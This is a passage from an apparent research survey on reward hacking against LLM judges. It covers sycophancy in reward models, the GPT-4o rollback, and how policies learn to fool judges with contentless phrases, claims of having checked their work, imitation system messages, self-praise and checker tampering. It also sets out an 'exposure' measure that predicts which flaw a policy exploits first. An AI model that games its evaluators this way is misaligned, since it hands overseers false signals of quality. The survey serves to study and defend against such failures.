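Shapira and colleagues tested this explanation on public pointwise reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Training against a judge that usually penalizes sycophancy can therefore still make a policy more sycophantic on a sizable minority of prompts.

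### How small judges do now

Recent reward models resist a user's wrong suggestions better than older ones, but none does so reliably. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five pointwise models on questions with known answers. They kept only the questions where a model scored the right answer highest, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. An ideal judge would side with every right suggestion and no wrong ones.

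| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | about 0.4 | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 3 | 0.6 | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 3 | 8 | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 | 8 | 31% | 89% |
| Allen AI, Llama 3.1 | 8 | 58% | 99.6% |

The two Qwen-based models came from the same training pipeline, and the larger was considerably less sycophantic. Across pipelines, size is a poor guide, as it was in Wang's experiment on grade-school math. The Allen AI model agreed with wrong suggestions more often than a Skywork model with less than a tenth of its parameters. High accuracy on a static benchmark didn't guarantee resistance either. The Llama-based Skywork model led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, yet it switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one in almost a third of cases.

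Only some of these errors are deference to the user. The DeBERTa model had already ranked all of these answers correctly, but when the user suggested the right answer, it chose that answer only 60% of the time. Any extra text in the prompt seems to make it less accurate. The Allen AI model is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it almost always followed right suggestions and followed wrong ones more than half the time.

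Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding the direction in a model's internal activations that represents agreement and deleting it. The same technique reduced biases about length and expressions of doubt. But it could not make the model agree less with wrong suggestions without side effects, such as making it agree less with right ones. Users are often right, so a judge that ignored their views would make other mistakes.

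Nadaf (2026) reports a more favorable result in *reward-lens*, a software library for studying the internals of reward models. Two pointwise models with 8 billion parameters, an earlier Skywork model and ArmoRM, scored sycophantic answers far lower than the alternatives. The effect sizes were −5.8 and −11.9 on Cohen's d, a scale on which 0.8 usually counts as large.

Those figures rest on two pairs of answers. Cohen's d divides the average difference by the spread of the differences, so two pairs that happen to give similar differences produce a very large value. Repetition had only one pair, and the tool returned infinity. Nadaf warns that the estimates are unstable and indicate only a direction.

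Another test in the same work gives only weak evidence that the Skywork model favors agreement in particular. Pushing the model's activations in a direction associated with agreement raised its score, but so did pushing them in the directions for the other five concepts tested, including hedging.

Given these results and the larger samples, good current reward models most likely penalize sycophancy on average but still reward it on a substantial minority of prompts. All of these judges were pointwise, and only the best-of-n test by Shapira and colleagues involved optimizing against the judge.

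### Sycophancy from other stages of training

A policy's sycophancy may not come from its judge. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open model families with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, using three benchmarks. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

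In one model family, OLMo 3, the largest increase in agreement with users' opinions (11.7 points) came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can verify.

These results don't rule out judges as a source of sycophancy. Models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so some sycophancy may come from the judges used to train those models. In all three families' preference data, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy. The three families learned from fixed sets of preference pairs, so the study did not measure the different kind of pressure that comes from prolonged training against one small judge.

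*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five model lineages and found that models rarely drop a correct answer when the user objects before fine-tuning, but every later version does. This partly conflicts with Yang, Zehr and colleagues, who recorded high rates of giving in before fine-tuning as well. Models at that stage often produce malformed replies in conversation, which makes them hard to score and may explain the difference. Neither study suggests that models need preference training to start giving in.

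Sycophancy may come from a general tendency to give too much weight to any claim in the text a model is given, rather than from a specific tendency to please users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that when a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, models defer to the outside source more often. A judge built from such a model might therefore give too much weight to the user's claim, even if its training never rewarded flattery.

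### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed product involved an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update finished rolling out on April 25, 2025 and made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

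The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said the user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favor agreeable answers.

OpenAI's offline evaluations before release were generally positive, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

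The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward was based on. A model that had learned to earn approval by agreeing would do well on both the ratings and the reward.

Nothing published links this episode to a small judge. In its account, OpenAI doesn't give the size of any model that supplied rewards, and it attributes the problem to the mix of signals and to what users tend to approve of. The episode is evidence that optimizing for approval can make a real product more sycophantic, and that this can go undetected even when test results are favorable.

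### Answers that vouch for themselves

Self-praise works, whatever the user believes, if a judge treats an answer's description of itself as evidence of quality. Its mildest form is sounding certain. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers and "The answer is" before others. All five of their reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt. When only the right answer expressed doubt, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

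They also attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each right answer and recorded which label a reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated judge would favor high confidence mainly on questions it could answer itself. The correlation between the preferred label and the judge's own correctness ranged from 0.00 for DeBERTa to 0.35 for the Llama-based Skywork model. A policy trained against such judges can be rewarded for sounding sure whether or not it is right.

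Not every judge rewards confidence. Nadaf's Skywork model scored confident answers lower and ArmoRM scored them higher, although again on only two pairs. These tests are also much milder than one in which the answer tells the judge that it deserves full marks.

### Errors that look right

The clearest case of convincing errors is the experiment described earlier, in which Zhou trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on its own verdicts. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K questions, then acted as a pointwise judge, scoring each answer without seeing the correct one. Its acceptance rate on test questions rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but its accuracy did not improve. Three runs gave similar results.

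Since one model played both roles, the judge might simply have become more lenient. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, show that a changing judge can greatly reduce answer quality. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on its own safety verdicts after corrupting some of them, so that only 72% agreed with a stronger evaluator. In the two rounds after the first update, answer quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the policy, but by only 0.1 when the original judge was frozen.

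Zhou ruled out this explanation by having the judge from before training score the new answers. On a sample of 128 questions, that judge's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 although the number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the wrong answers themselves had become more convincing.

Judges from other model families, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more wrong answers after it. The share they accepted rose from 48% to 57% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma judge. Both judges were lenient from the start, but training the policy removed most of their remaining ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Llama judge had accepted right answers 27 percentage points more often than wrong ones before the training, and the difference fell to 8 points afterwards. More than half of the wrong answers passed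 even when judges from all three families had to accept an answer.

A control experiment showed that the reward was the cause. Zhou kept the training method and data the same but rewarded answers that exactly matched the answer key. Accuracy rose by 0.03, and the difference between acceptance rate and accuracy changed by less than 0.01. When the judge's verdicts were the reward, the acceptance rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy stayed flat.

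The errors the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and were neatly laid out, with wrong arithmetic. Results were less consistent when a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model served as both policy and judge. Its acceptance rate rose from about 0.65 to between 0.81 and 0.86 in three of five runs, but not in the other two. In the three runs with exploitation, answers grew longer and at least 40% of them hit the length limit, so that model may have exploited a different weakness.

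### How far acceptance can outrun accuracy

Zhou's formula for the gap between acceptance rate and accuracy follows from counting what the judge accepts. With A as the policy's accuracy, and FPR and FNR as the judge's false-positive and false-negative rates, the judge accepts a fraction 1 − FNR of the right answers and a fraction FPR of the wrong ones, so

acceptance rate = A(1 − FNR) + (1 − A)FPR

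Subtracting A from both sides gives

gap = (1 − A) × FPR − A × FNR

which is at most 1 − A, the policy's error rate.

Before training, Zhou's model had A = 0.209, FPR = 0.651 and FNR = 0.036. The gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches an acceptance rate of 0.716. More than two thirds of the final gap of 0.74 therefore existed before training. Training added the rest by raising FPR above 0.9.

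GSM8K is easy for a model of this kind, so Zhou deliberately lowered the policy's accuracy by switching off its reasoning mode and having it return only a final answer and a short trace of its working. This left many errors for the judge to accept. When the policy could write out its reasoning, the gap was far smaller, at 0.09, but that result comes from a single run.

The judge was not much safer in that version. It still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but the policy gave fewer of them. At an accuracy of 0.20, the same false-positive rate would have produced a gap of about 0.43. On TruthfulQA, where the policy was right 89% of the time, the gap was slightly negative because the judge wrongly rejected more answers than it wrongly accepted.

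Suppressing a model's reasoning exaggerates the danger on easy math, but a hard task can produce the same low accuracy with reasoning on. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model solve 120 recent programming problems with its reasoning mode on, judge its own programs, and keep the one it scored highest. Hidden tests determined whether the programs worked. As the number of samples per problem rose from one to 16, the gap between the judge's scores and the test results grew from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of working programs rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. When an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 judge chose among the same programs, the gap at 16 samples fell to 0.38, and it fell further when that judge had to commit to its own solution first.

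The judge's instructions also affected its scores. A Llama judge with 8 billion parameters understated the quality of the programs it chose by 0.11 under a strict prompt and overstated it by 0.72 under a lenient one.

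## Adversarial phrasing, and which flaws a policy finds first

Adversarial phrasing is wording that wins a judge's approval without giving it any content to check, unlike a convincing wrong answer, which contains reasoning the judge could check. The published examples fall into a few broad classes: bare symbols or random characters, stock openings to a solution that never follows, flat assertions that the answer is correct, and text that imitates a verdict or an instruction to the judge. The self-praise and formatting described earlier usually accompany an answer, but these phrases replace it, so a policy that learns to rely on one stops doing the task.

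### Judges that accept empty answers

A policy can fool a judge in this way even when the judge is given the correct answer and only has to compare the policy's answer with it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter judge of this kind. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and were mostly stock opening phrases, but the judge kept rewarding them.

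Zhao and colleagues then gave pointwise judges, whose prompts included the correct answer, ten answers with no content, each only a symbol or a stock opening. Averaged over five sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judge accepted them 12.6% of the time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 judge 76.9%, and GPT-4o 14.6%. Larger judges were not reliably safer, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judge accepted 66.8%. The smallest Qwen 2.5 judge, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers barely agreed with people's.

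To fix this, they had GPT-4o-mini write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled these sentences as wrong answers. They added them to 160,000 ordinary verdicts and fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on the combined data. On average, the 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the empty answers and the 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8%. None of the ten test phrases had appeared in the training data. The smaller judge still agreed with human graders about as well as the best judges tested.

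Most of this improvement may have come from ordinary fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the 160,000 verdicts without the extra examples accepted 1.1% of the empty answers. Its highest acceptance rate for any phrase on any set of questions was 11.5%, and the extra examples cut that to 2.9%. The comparison with the original Qwen model is less exact, because that model had a different prompt. All of these rates were measured on a fixed list of phrases, and a policy in training can produce others.

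### Known flaws that policies leave alone

A judge can fail such tests without being exploited in training. Huang and colleagues gave 13 kinds of adversarial answer to the two 1.5-billion-parameter checkers described earlier, one fine-tuned for the task and the other its base model. Across the six kinds in their main results, the base model accepted 5% to 26% of the bad answers and the fine-tuned checker accepted 11% to 35%. Yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned checker, and only after about 450 training steps. The researchers suspect that their 7-billion-parameter policy was not strong enough to exploit the base model's flaws.

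EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar difficulty in programming. The project assembled about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, but Qwen models learned the exploits very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for some.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a simple explanation. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy actually produces and the judge actually rewards. For each pattern, meaning one class of contentless answer, they define

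exposure = propensity × false-positive rate

where propensity is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and the false-positive rate is the share of those that the judge accepts. Multiplying by the number of answers sampled per training step gives the expected number of rewarded examples per step, which is how the exposure figures below are expressed.

Suppose a run samples 256 answers per step. The starting policy gives a stock opening and nothing else in 4% of its answers, and the judge accepts 30% of those. That makes about ten such answers per step, of which about three earn a reward:

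256 × 0.04 × 0.30 = 3.07

The policy gives a bare symbol in only 0.3% of its answers, but the judge accepts 90% of them:

256 × 0.003 × 0.90 = 0.69

The policy will probably exploit the stock opening first, because that opening earns it rewards more than four times as fast as the symbol does. A test of the judge alone would rank the symbol as the worse flaw.

Zhou's risk score, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, estimates how much exploitation to expect. Exposure is the part of that share due to one pattern, so it estimates which kind of exploitation will come first.

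### Testing the prediction

The policy that Lyu and colleagues studied, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced their 14 patterns too rarely on its own for a test. Only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers followed any of the patterns. Even if a judge accepted every such answer, the policy would collect fewer than 0.03 rewards per step.

They therefore planted the patterns before reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with contentless ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated across three versions of the policy so that every pattern had each share once. Because a judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same while the pattern's share changed, they could test whether the policy's propensity to produce a pattern itself made a difference.

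The policy then trained with GRPO on mathematics problems with whole-number answers for 300 steps, each with 32 prompts and eight answers per prompt. The only reward came from a pointwise judge, which compared each answer with the correct one. Six of the seven judges had between 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the seventh had 35 billion. Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges, nine used three judges held back to test whether the results carried over, and three were control runs with no planted patterns.

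Lyu and colleagues recorded each exposure score before training. For each pattern, they measured the share of test answers that followed the pattern and were wrong, but that the judge accepted. They counted the pattern as exploited when this share had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. The table shows how often each measure ranked the first exploited pattern highest. It also shows each measure's AUROC on the core runs, which is the chance that an exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one.

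| Measure taken before training | Ranked the first exploited pattern highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Static accuracy of the judge | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that exploitation tended to occur with the more accurate judges. But static accuracy was bound to do badly here, since it gives each judge a single number and cannot distinguish between that judge's flaws. The false-positive rate did better, separating exploited from unexploited patterns almost as well as exposure did. It was clearly worse than exposure only at predicting which pattern would be exploited first. The 12 runs share three starting policies, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would.

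Exposure also explains much of the puzzle about the two 1.5-billion-parameter checkers, which were among the core judges. Huang and colleagues had found them about equally easy to fool on average across many symbols, with acceptance rates of 24% and 30%. When Lyu and colleagues tested the exact symbol they had planted, the base model accepted it on 13% of problems and the fine-tuned checker on 63%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs and the base model in one, which was the only base-model run where any pattern had an exposure above 1.92. In the main runs, no policy exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

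At the other extreme, a 0.5-billion-parameter judge trained to give a verdict without reasoning accepted each planted pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. The policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues got a similar result with a 3-billion-parameter judge from the same family, whose rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

### When the two factors disagree

In the main runs, planted text replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with only two planted patterns each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each pair, the policy produced one pattern more often and the judge accepted the other more often. The table gives one of the two runs for each pair. The judge had 7 billion parameters for the second pair and 1.5 billion for the other two.

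| Pair | Pattern | Produced | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim to have checked the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes, step 60 |
| 1 | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| 2 | Bare symbol | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | yes, step 40 |
| 2 | Stock opening | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | no |
| 3 | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes, step 60 |
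| 3 | Imitation system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

In all six runs, the policy found the pattern with the higher exposure first. Predictions based on the false-positive rate alone would have been wrong for the first two pairs, and those based on propensity alone would have been wrong for the third.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation starts. In the main runs, the policy collected between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before it began exploiting it, and exploitation began at a step of about 280 divided by the exposure. In the example above, the policy would start exploiting the stock opening around step 90 and the symbol around step 400, which is after the run ends. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation began earlier, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step.

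Lyu and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer patches a flaw, by repeating earlier runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of the four new runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and it exploited a different one only 10 or 20 steps later than it had exploited the first pattern in the original run. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate predicted it in none. A developer who patches the flaw that the judge accepts most often may therefore gain nothing, and even patching the one that the policy would exploit first may gain very little time.

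Exposure is less useful for predicting what happens after the first exploitation. In six of the 46 runs, a second pattern later became common, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Under GRPO, a pattern becomes more common when it scores higher than the rest of its group. At first, the rest are mostly honest attempts, which are rarely right on hard problems, so almost any pattern the judge accepts can spread. Once the first pattern fills most of the group, another can displace it only if the judge accepts it even more often and the policy still produces it occasionally.

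### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues trained policies on either hard problems, where the untrained policy succeeded in one or two of eight attempts, or easy ones, where it succeeded in five to seven. They ran twelve core pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair differed only in which pool of problems they used. In seven pairs, exploitation occurred on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 and still did not spread.

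GRPO's normalization suggests why. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, giving each of them a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean reward is q, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7), using the common version that divides by 7 instead of 8. The normalized reward of an accepted answer, usually called its advantage, is then

(1 − q) / √(8q(1 − q)/7) = √(7(1 − q)/(8q))

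On a hard prompt where the judge accepts only one of eight answers (q = 1/8), that answer has an advantage of 2.47. On an easy prompt where it accepts six (q = 6/8), each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.54. The same trick is therefore reinforced more than four times as strongly on the hard prompt.

The penalty for a failed trick changes in the opposite direction. A rejected answer has an advantage of −√(7q/(8(1 − q))).

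| Answers accepted in the group | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected | Average for a pattern accepted half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.47 | −0.35 | +1.06 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.54 | −1.62 | −0.54 |

The last column shows that training would reinforce the pattern on the hard prompt and suppress it on the easy one. In general, a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's answers as a whole. In the actual runs, the three judges that the policy exploited accepted 19 to 23% of answers to hard problems early in training, and 61 to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted trick had about 2.6 times the advantage on hard problems that it had on easy ones. However, the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the entire difference.

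Policies can learn some exploits even on easy tasks. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a program, rather than a judge model, gave a 1-billion-parameter Llama policy a hidden reward for using an arbitrary word in a writing task. The word appeared in half the answers after 38 steps when the official task was nearly impossible, after about 50 when the policy had full marks from the start, and after 58 to 77 when the policy could still steadily improve at the task.

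The difference probably arises because the secret word earned a bonus on top of the task's reward. When every answer to an easy prompt already gets full marks, only the bonus distinguishes them. A contentless phrase earns no more than an honest correct answer, so a policy gains little by using one on easy prompts. If this is right, easy prompts protect against phrases that replace an answer, but not against traits such as length or self-praise that a policy can add to a correct one.

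### How far the predictions carry

The three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues predicted which planted pattern a 1.5-billion-parameter policy would exploit first, on mathematics problems, against pointwise judges that have the correct answer. They did not test pairwise rankers or open-ended tasks. Their 14 patterns also leave out anything a stronger policy might invent, including the elaborate deceptive answers that policies learn when trained against reasoning judges.

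However, exploitation can start without deliberate planting. The policies in the experiments by Huang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues found contentless answers on their own. Scale may be part of the reason, since Huang and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers per step, 32 times as many as Lyu and colleagues. At the combined natural rate that Lyu and colleagues measured for their 14 patterns, a contentless answer would appear on average about once per step in the larger runs and about once every 36 steps in the smaller ones. It is unclear how directly these counts compare, because each update averages over all the answers in its batch.

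Patterns can also enter a policy's training data by accident, for example when developers fine-tune it on another model's answers. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) gave models a number puzzle and a way to tamper with the program that checked their solutions. The models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples showed it, and reinforcement learning brought the behavior back. That 1% is close to the dose of each pattern in the runs with two planted patterns.

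A low initial propensity seems to delay exploitation without removing the danger. In Prime Intellect's experiments, policies that started with a rewarded word in 7.8% of their answers took 11 steps to use it in half of them, while policies that started at 0.3% took 45 steps. A word that began in 0.16% of answers had reached 48% by step 100 and was still spreading. The rule that time is inversely proportional to exposure did not hold here, since a word that was initially 25 times as common spread only about four times as fast.

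Other training settings matter too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied 325 runs in which policies of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters learned to cheat on programming tests, again with no judge model. Policies that cheated more often before training did not always take up cheating sooner. Sampling more answers per prompt made them take it up sooner, as the exposure account predicts. Putting easy problems first had the same effect, perhaps because it concentrates the hard problems late in training, when honest successes compete less with cheating. These results suggest using exposure to rank flaws within one planned run, and being more cautious about comparing runs with different settings.

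Measuring exposure before training takes fairly few samples when the dangerous patterns are common enough to matter soon. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples from each starting policy on each pool of problems, about 5% of what a single training run generates. A pattern that never appeared among them would have an exposure of at most about 0.19. For much rarer behavior, EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* considers importance sampling, which draws exploits from a model that produces them often and reweights them by how likely the policy is to write them. But many different texts can carry out the same exploit, so an estimate may miss much of the exploit's total probability.

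The judge's false-positive rate also has to be measured in the exact setup used in training. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving the question out of the prompt cut the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's average rate on one set of mathematics problems from 22% to 6%. Without the question, the judge accepted no phrase more than 22% of the time. Lyu and colleagues also left the question out, but they gave the same judge different instructions and let it reason first, and it accepted one of the same phrases 86% of the time.

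### Planting the bias in the judge

Lyu and colleagues changed the policy and left the judges' natural flaws alone. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did the opposite. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a known bias to a judge:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge detected a chosen trait in the answer, and 0 otherwise. The four traits were certain words, blessings, self-praise and a rigid format. Unlike the contentless phrases, all four can appear in a good answer. The policy had 4 billion parameters, and both judges were pointwise models with 27 billion, so neither judge counts as small. The tasks came from VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following prompts, and from HealthBench.

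Because the two parts of the reward are separate, CHERRL shows when the bonus starts to drive training. Exploitation appeared in six of the eight combinations of trait and task, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exceptions were blessings on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the policy rarely produced those traits on those tasks, which would fit the exposure account.

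They call the speed with which a policy starts exploiting a bias its discoverability, and link it to whether the trait tends to appear in good answers anyway. Over the first 60 steps, they calculated

odds ratio = odds of the trait among successful answers / odds of the trait among unsuccessful answers

counting an answer as successful if the ordinary judge scored it above 0.5. If 10% of unsuccessful answers praised themselves, for instance, an odds ratio of 0.53 would mean that about 5.6% of successful ones did.

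| Task | Rewarded trait | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each task, a higher odds ratio goes with earlier exploitation. Ordinary learning may spread a trait that accompanies success, which gives the bonus more examples to reinforce. But six runs are too few to separate this effect from that of how common each trait was at the start. The odds ratio is also calculated from the early part of the run, so unlike exposure, it is not a forecast made before training.

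Exploitability, the speed at which a trait spreads once exploitation has begun, follows a different pattern. In five of the six runs, the trait's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the rigid format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. Changing the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0 made almost no difference to that pace. The policy's own ability was probably the limit, because when Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained policy to produce each trait, it succeeded at least 95% of the time with the other three traits but only 66% with the format.

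Self-praise, the trait the policy was slowest to adopt, hurt performance the most. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. It ended at 44.4 with a bonus for certain words and at 43.2 with a bonus for blessings.

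## Changing how the judge decides: pairs, reasoning, answering first and debate

Fixing a judge's flaws one at a time protects only against flaws the developer has already found. Changing how the judge reaches a verdict might also protect against flaws nobody has thought of. Researchers have tested four such changes: showing the judge a rival answer, letting it reason before the verdict, making it answer the question itself first, and adding a critic that argues against the policy's answer.

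### Showing the judge a rival answer

A judge may miss a mistake when it sees an answer alone but notice it when comparing that answer with a correct one. In the earlier example of the discounted coat, a judge might accept £96 as the original price. The mistake should be easier to see if a rival answer gives £100 and shows that 20% off £100 is the £80 sale price.

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested comparing solutions in pairs on competition mathematics. Their policy was similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and their judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, both of unpublished size. The judge saw two of the policy's solutions to a problem and picked one, which earned a reward of 1 while the other earned 0. The policy exploited this judge faster than when the same judge scored solutions one at a time, with the same number of judgments. They concluded that comparing pairs trained the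 policy more efficiently toward the judge's preferences, which depended on more than correctness. The test was preliminary, with no separate validation set and no close reading of the solutions.

A calculation suggests one reason why a correct rival may not help. Suppose a policy writes eight answers to a hard problem, two of them correct, and a pairwise ranker always prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. The highest-ranked wrong answer loses to the two correct ones but beats the other five wrong ones, so its win rate is 5/7. That is above the group's average of 1/2, and GRPO gives it a normalized reward of +0.65. If a pointwise judge accepted only the two correct answers, every wrong answer would get −0.58. So even a ranker that never prefers a wrong answer to a correct one can reinforce whatever makes some wrong answers rank above others.

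Pairwise judges also seem easier to distract than judges that score each answer separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and had another model rewrite the one the judge had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its content. On average, this reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of preferences based on separate scores.

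| Judge | Reversed, separate scores | Reversed, pairwise | Ties, separate scores | Ties, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The number in each name is the judge's size in billions of parameters, and size made little difference. The pairwise judges could declare a tie but rarely did, so style often decided the winner when the answers were equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a related problem in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. When they scored two answers separately, the scores differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. They still picked winners in direct comparisons, and on many questions the winner changed when the comparison was repeated.

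Separate scores are probably stable partly because they are coarse. A judge that gives most answers the same score will seldom change its preference, but it will also miss real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), two answers to the same prompt received identical scores 67% of the time, and answers almost always tied for the top score, so best-of-n had no clear winner. When GPT-5 compared answers directly on 7,000 pairs, it recovered much of the lost information. Pairs may therefore work better for mild selection with a capable judge.

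Developers also avoid ties in training, which may reduce the advantage of pointwise scoring. Liu and colleagues, for instance, averaged the marks from 0 to 9, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If an assertive tone moves a little probability from 7 to 8, the most likely mark stays the same but the reward rises, and GRPO can reinforce the difference.

Pairwise comparison gave better results in two training experiments, but neither isolates the effect of showing the judge two outputs together. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter policy on creative writing. The policy's answers were 31% shorter with a pairwise judge that writes out its evaluation than with a reward model that gave a single score, and they contained about a seventh as much self-justifying text. But the two runs also used different reinforcement learning algorithms. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained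 image generators, whose pictures drifted toward a dark style when trained on a reward model's scores. Converting the same model's scores into win rates within each group of images greatly reduced the drift. The reward model still scored each image alone, so the improvement came from how the scores were converted into rewards.

Liu and colleagues also trained two pairwise judges with 8 billion parameters, one that reasoned before its verdict and one that didn't. The judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, on 90.0% of pairs in a fixed test set, and the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 policy severely exploited the judge without reasoning, but its gold score stayed high when it was trained against the reasoning judge. Pointwise judges showed the same contrast, so in these experiments reasoning mattered more than whether the judge saw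 one answer or two.

### Letting the judge reason

A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict can check the steps in an answer and compare the answer with what the user asked for, instead of relying only on its first impression, as it must when it gives a verdict at once.

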